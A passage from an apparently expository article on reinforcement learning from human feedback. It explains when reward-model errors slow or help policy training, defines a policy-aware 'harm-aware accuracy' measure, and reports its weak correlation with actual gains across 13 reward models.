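The last row is the surprising one. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 40 per cent, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.26. By the formula for $\theta_y$, the mediocre response's parameter at first rises 34 times as fast as the best one's, because the policy writes it more often. Soon the policy writes the mediocre response almost every time. By then the best response is rarer than it was at the start and only 0.2 points better than the average, so its parameter rises slowly. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response's parameter rises, and it does so from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this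 error can be arbitrarily long when the best response starts out rare enough. The proof assumes that raising one response's parameter doesn't change the others. In real networks, the probabilities of similar responses rise together, so learning the mediocre response may help the policy learn the best one if the two are similar.

The same kind of stalling also occurred in a real language model with 1.7 billion parameters, which had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could leave the policy satisfying only the easier one. Rewarding only fully correct answers let it learn both in roughly half the runs, but in the rest it learned neither.

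The result in the fourth row and Fluri and colleagues' counterexamples, which rely on errors in rare responses, point to different conclusions because they assume different amounts of training. Fluri and colleagues consider a fully optimised policy, whereas Shang and colleagues prove that a rare error stays harmless for a limited time, and the rarity they require grows exponentially with that time. An error in one response per million may therefore be safe to ignore in a short training run but determine the outcome of a longer one.

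They use the classification to define harm-aware accuracy. For a pair in which people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$, it counts the reward model as right if

$$r(x,y^-)<\max\{\,r(x,y^+),\ \bar r(x)\,\}$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of ten answers that the policy writes to the same prompt. If that average is 0.5, a reward model that scores the preferred response 0.1 and the other 0.3 is wrong by ordinary accuracy but right by this measure, since training would push the policy away from both. The measure therefore also forgives a reward model that scores an excellent response below average, which is a real loss if the policy could have learned to write it.

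Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and measured true quality with a separate reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the gain never reached 0.4. Their published scores for three of the policies give these Spearman correlations:

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
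|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | just under 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with no relationship. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to generate did not consistently help. These figures also come from the prompts used in training. On prompts and responses from RewardBench 2, the correlations for the two Llama policies fall to −0.1 and −0.4, so a measure that takes the policy into account still needs relevant test pairs.

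One of the 13 reward models, a 1.8-billion-parameter model from the InternLM2 family, raised OLMo's true quality by 0.28, more than any of the others. When it trained the smaller Llama policy, true quality fell by 1.9, while the other 12 reward models all improved that policy. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8 per cent in both cases because the test pairs were the same, and its harm-aware accuracy was 85.4 per cent for OLMo and 85.0 per cent for Llama. The large difference in true quality appeared only after each policy was trained and a separate judge scored its new answers.
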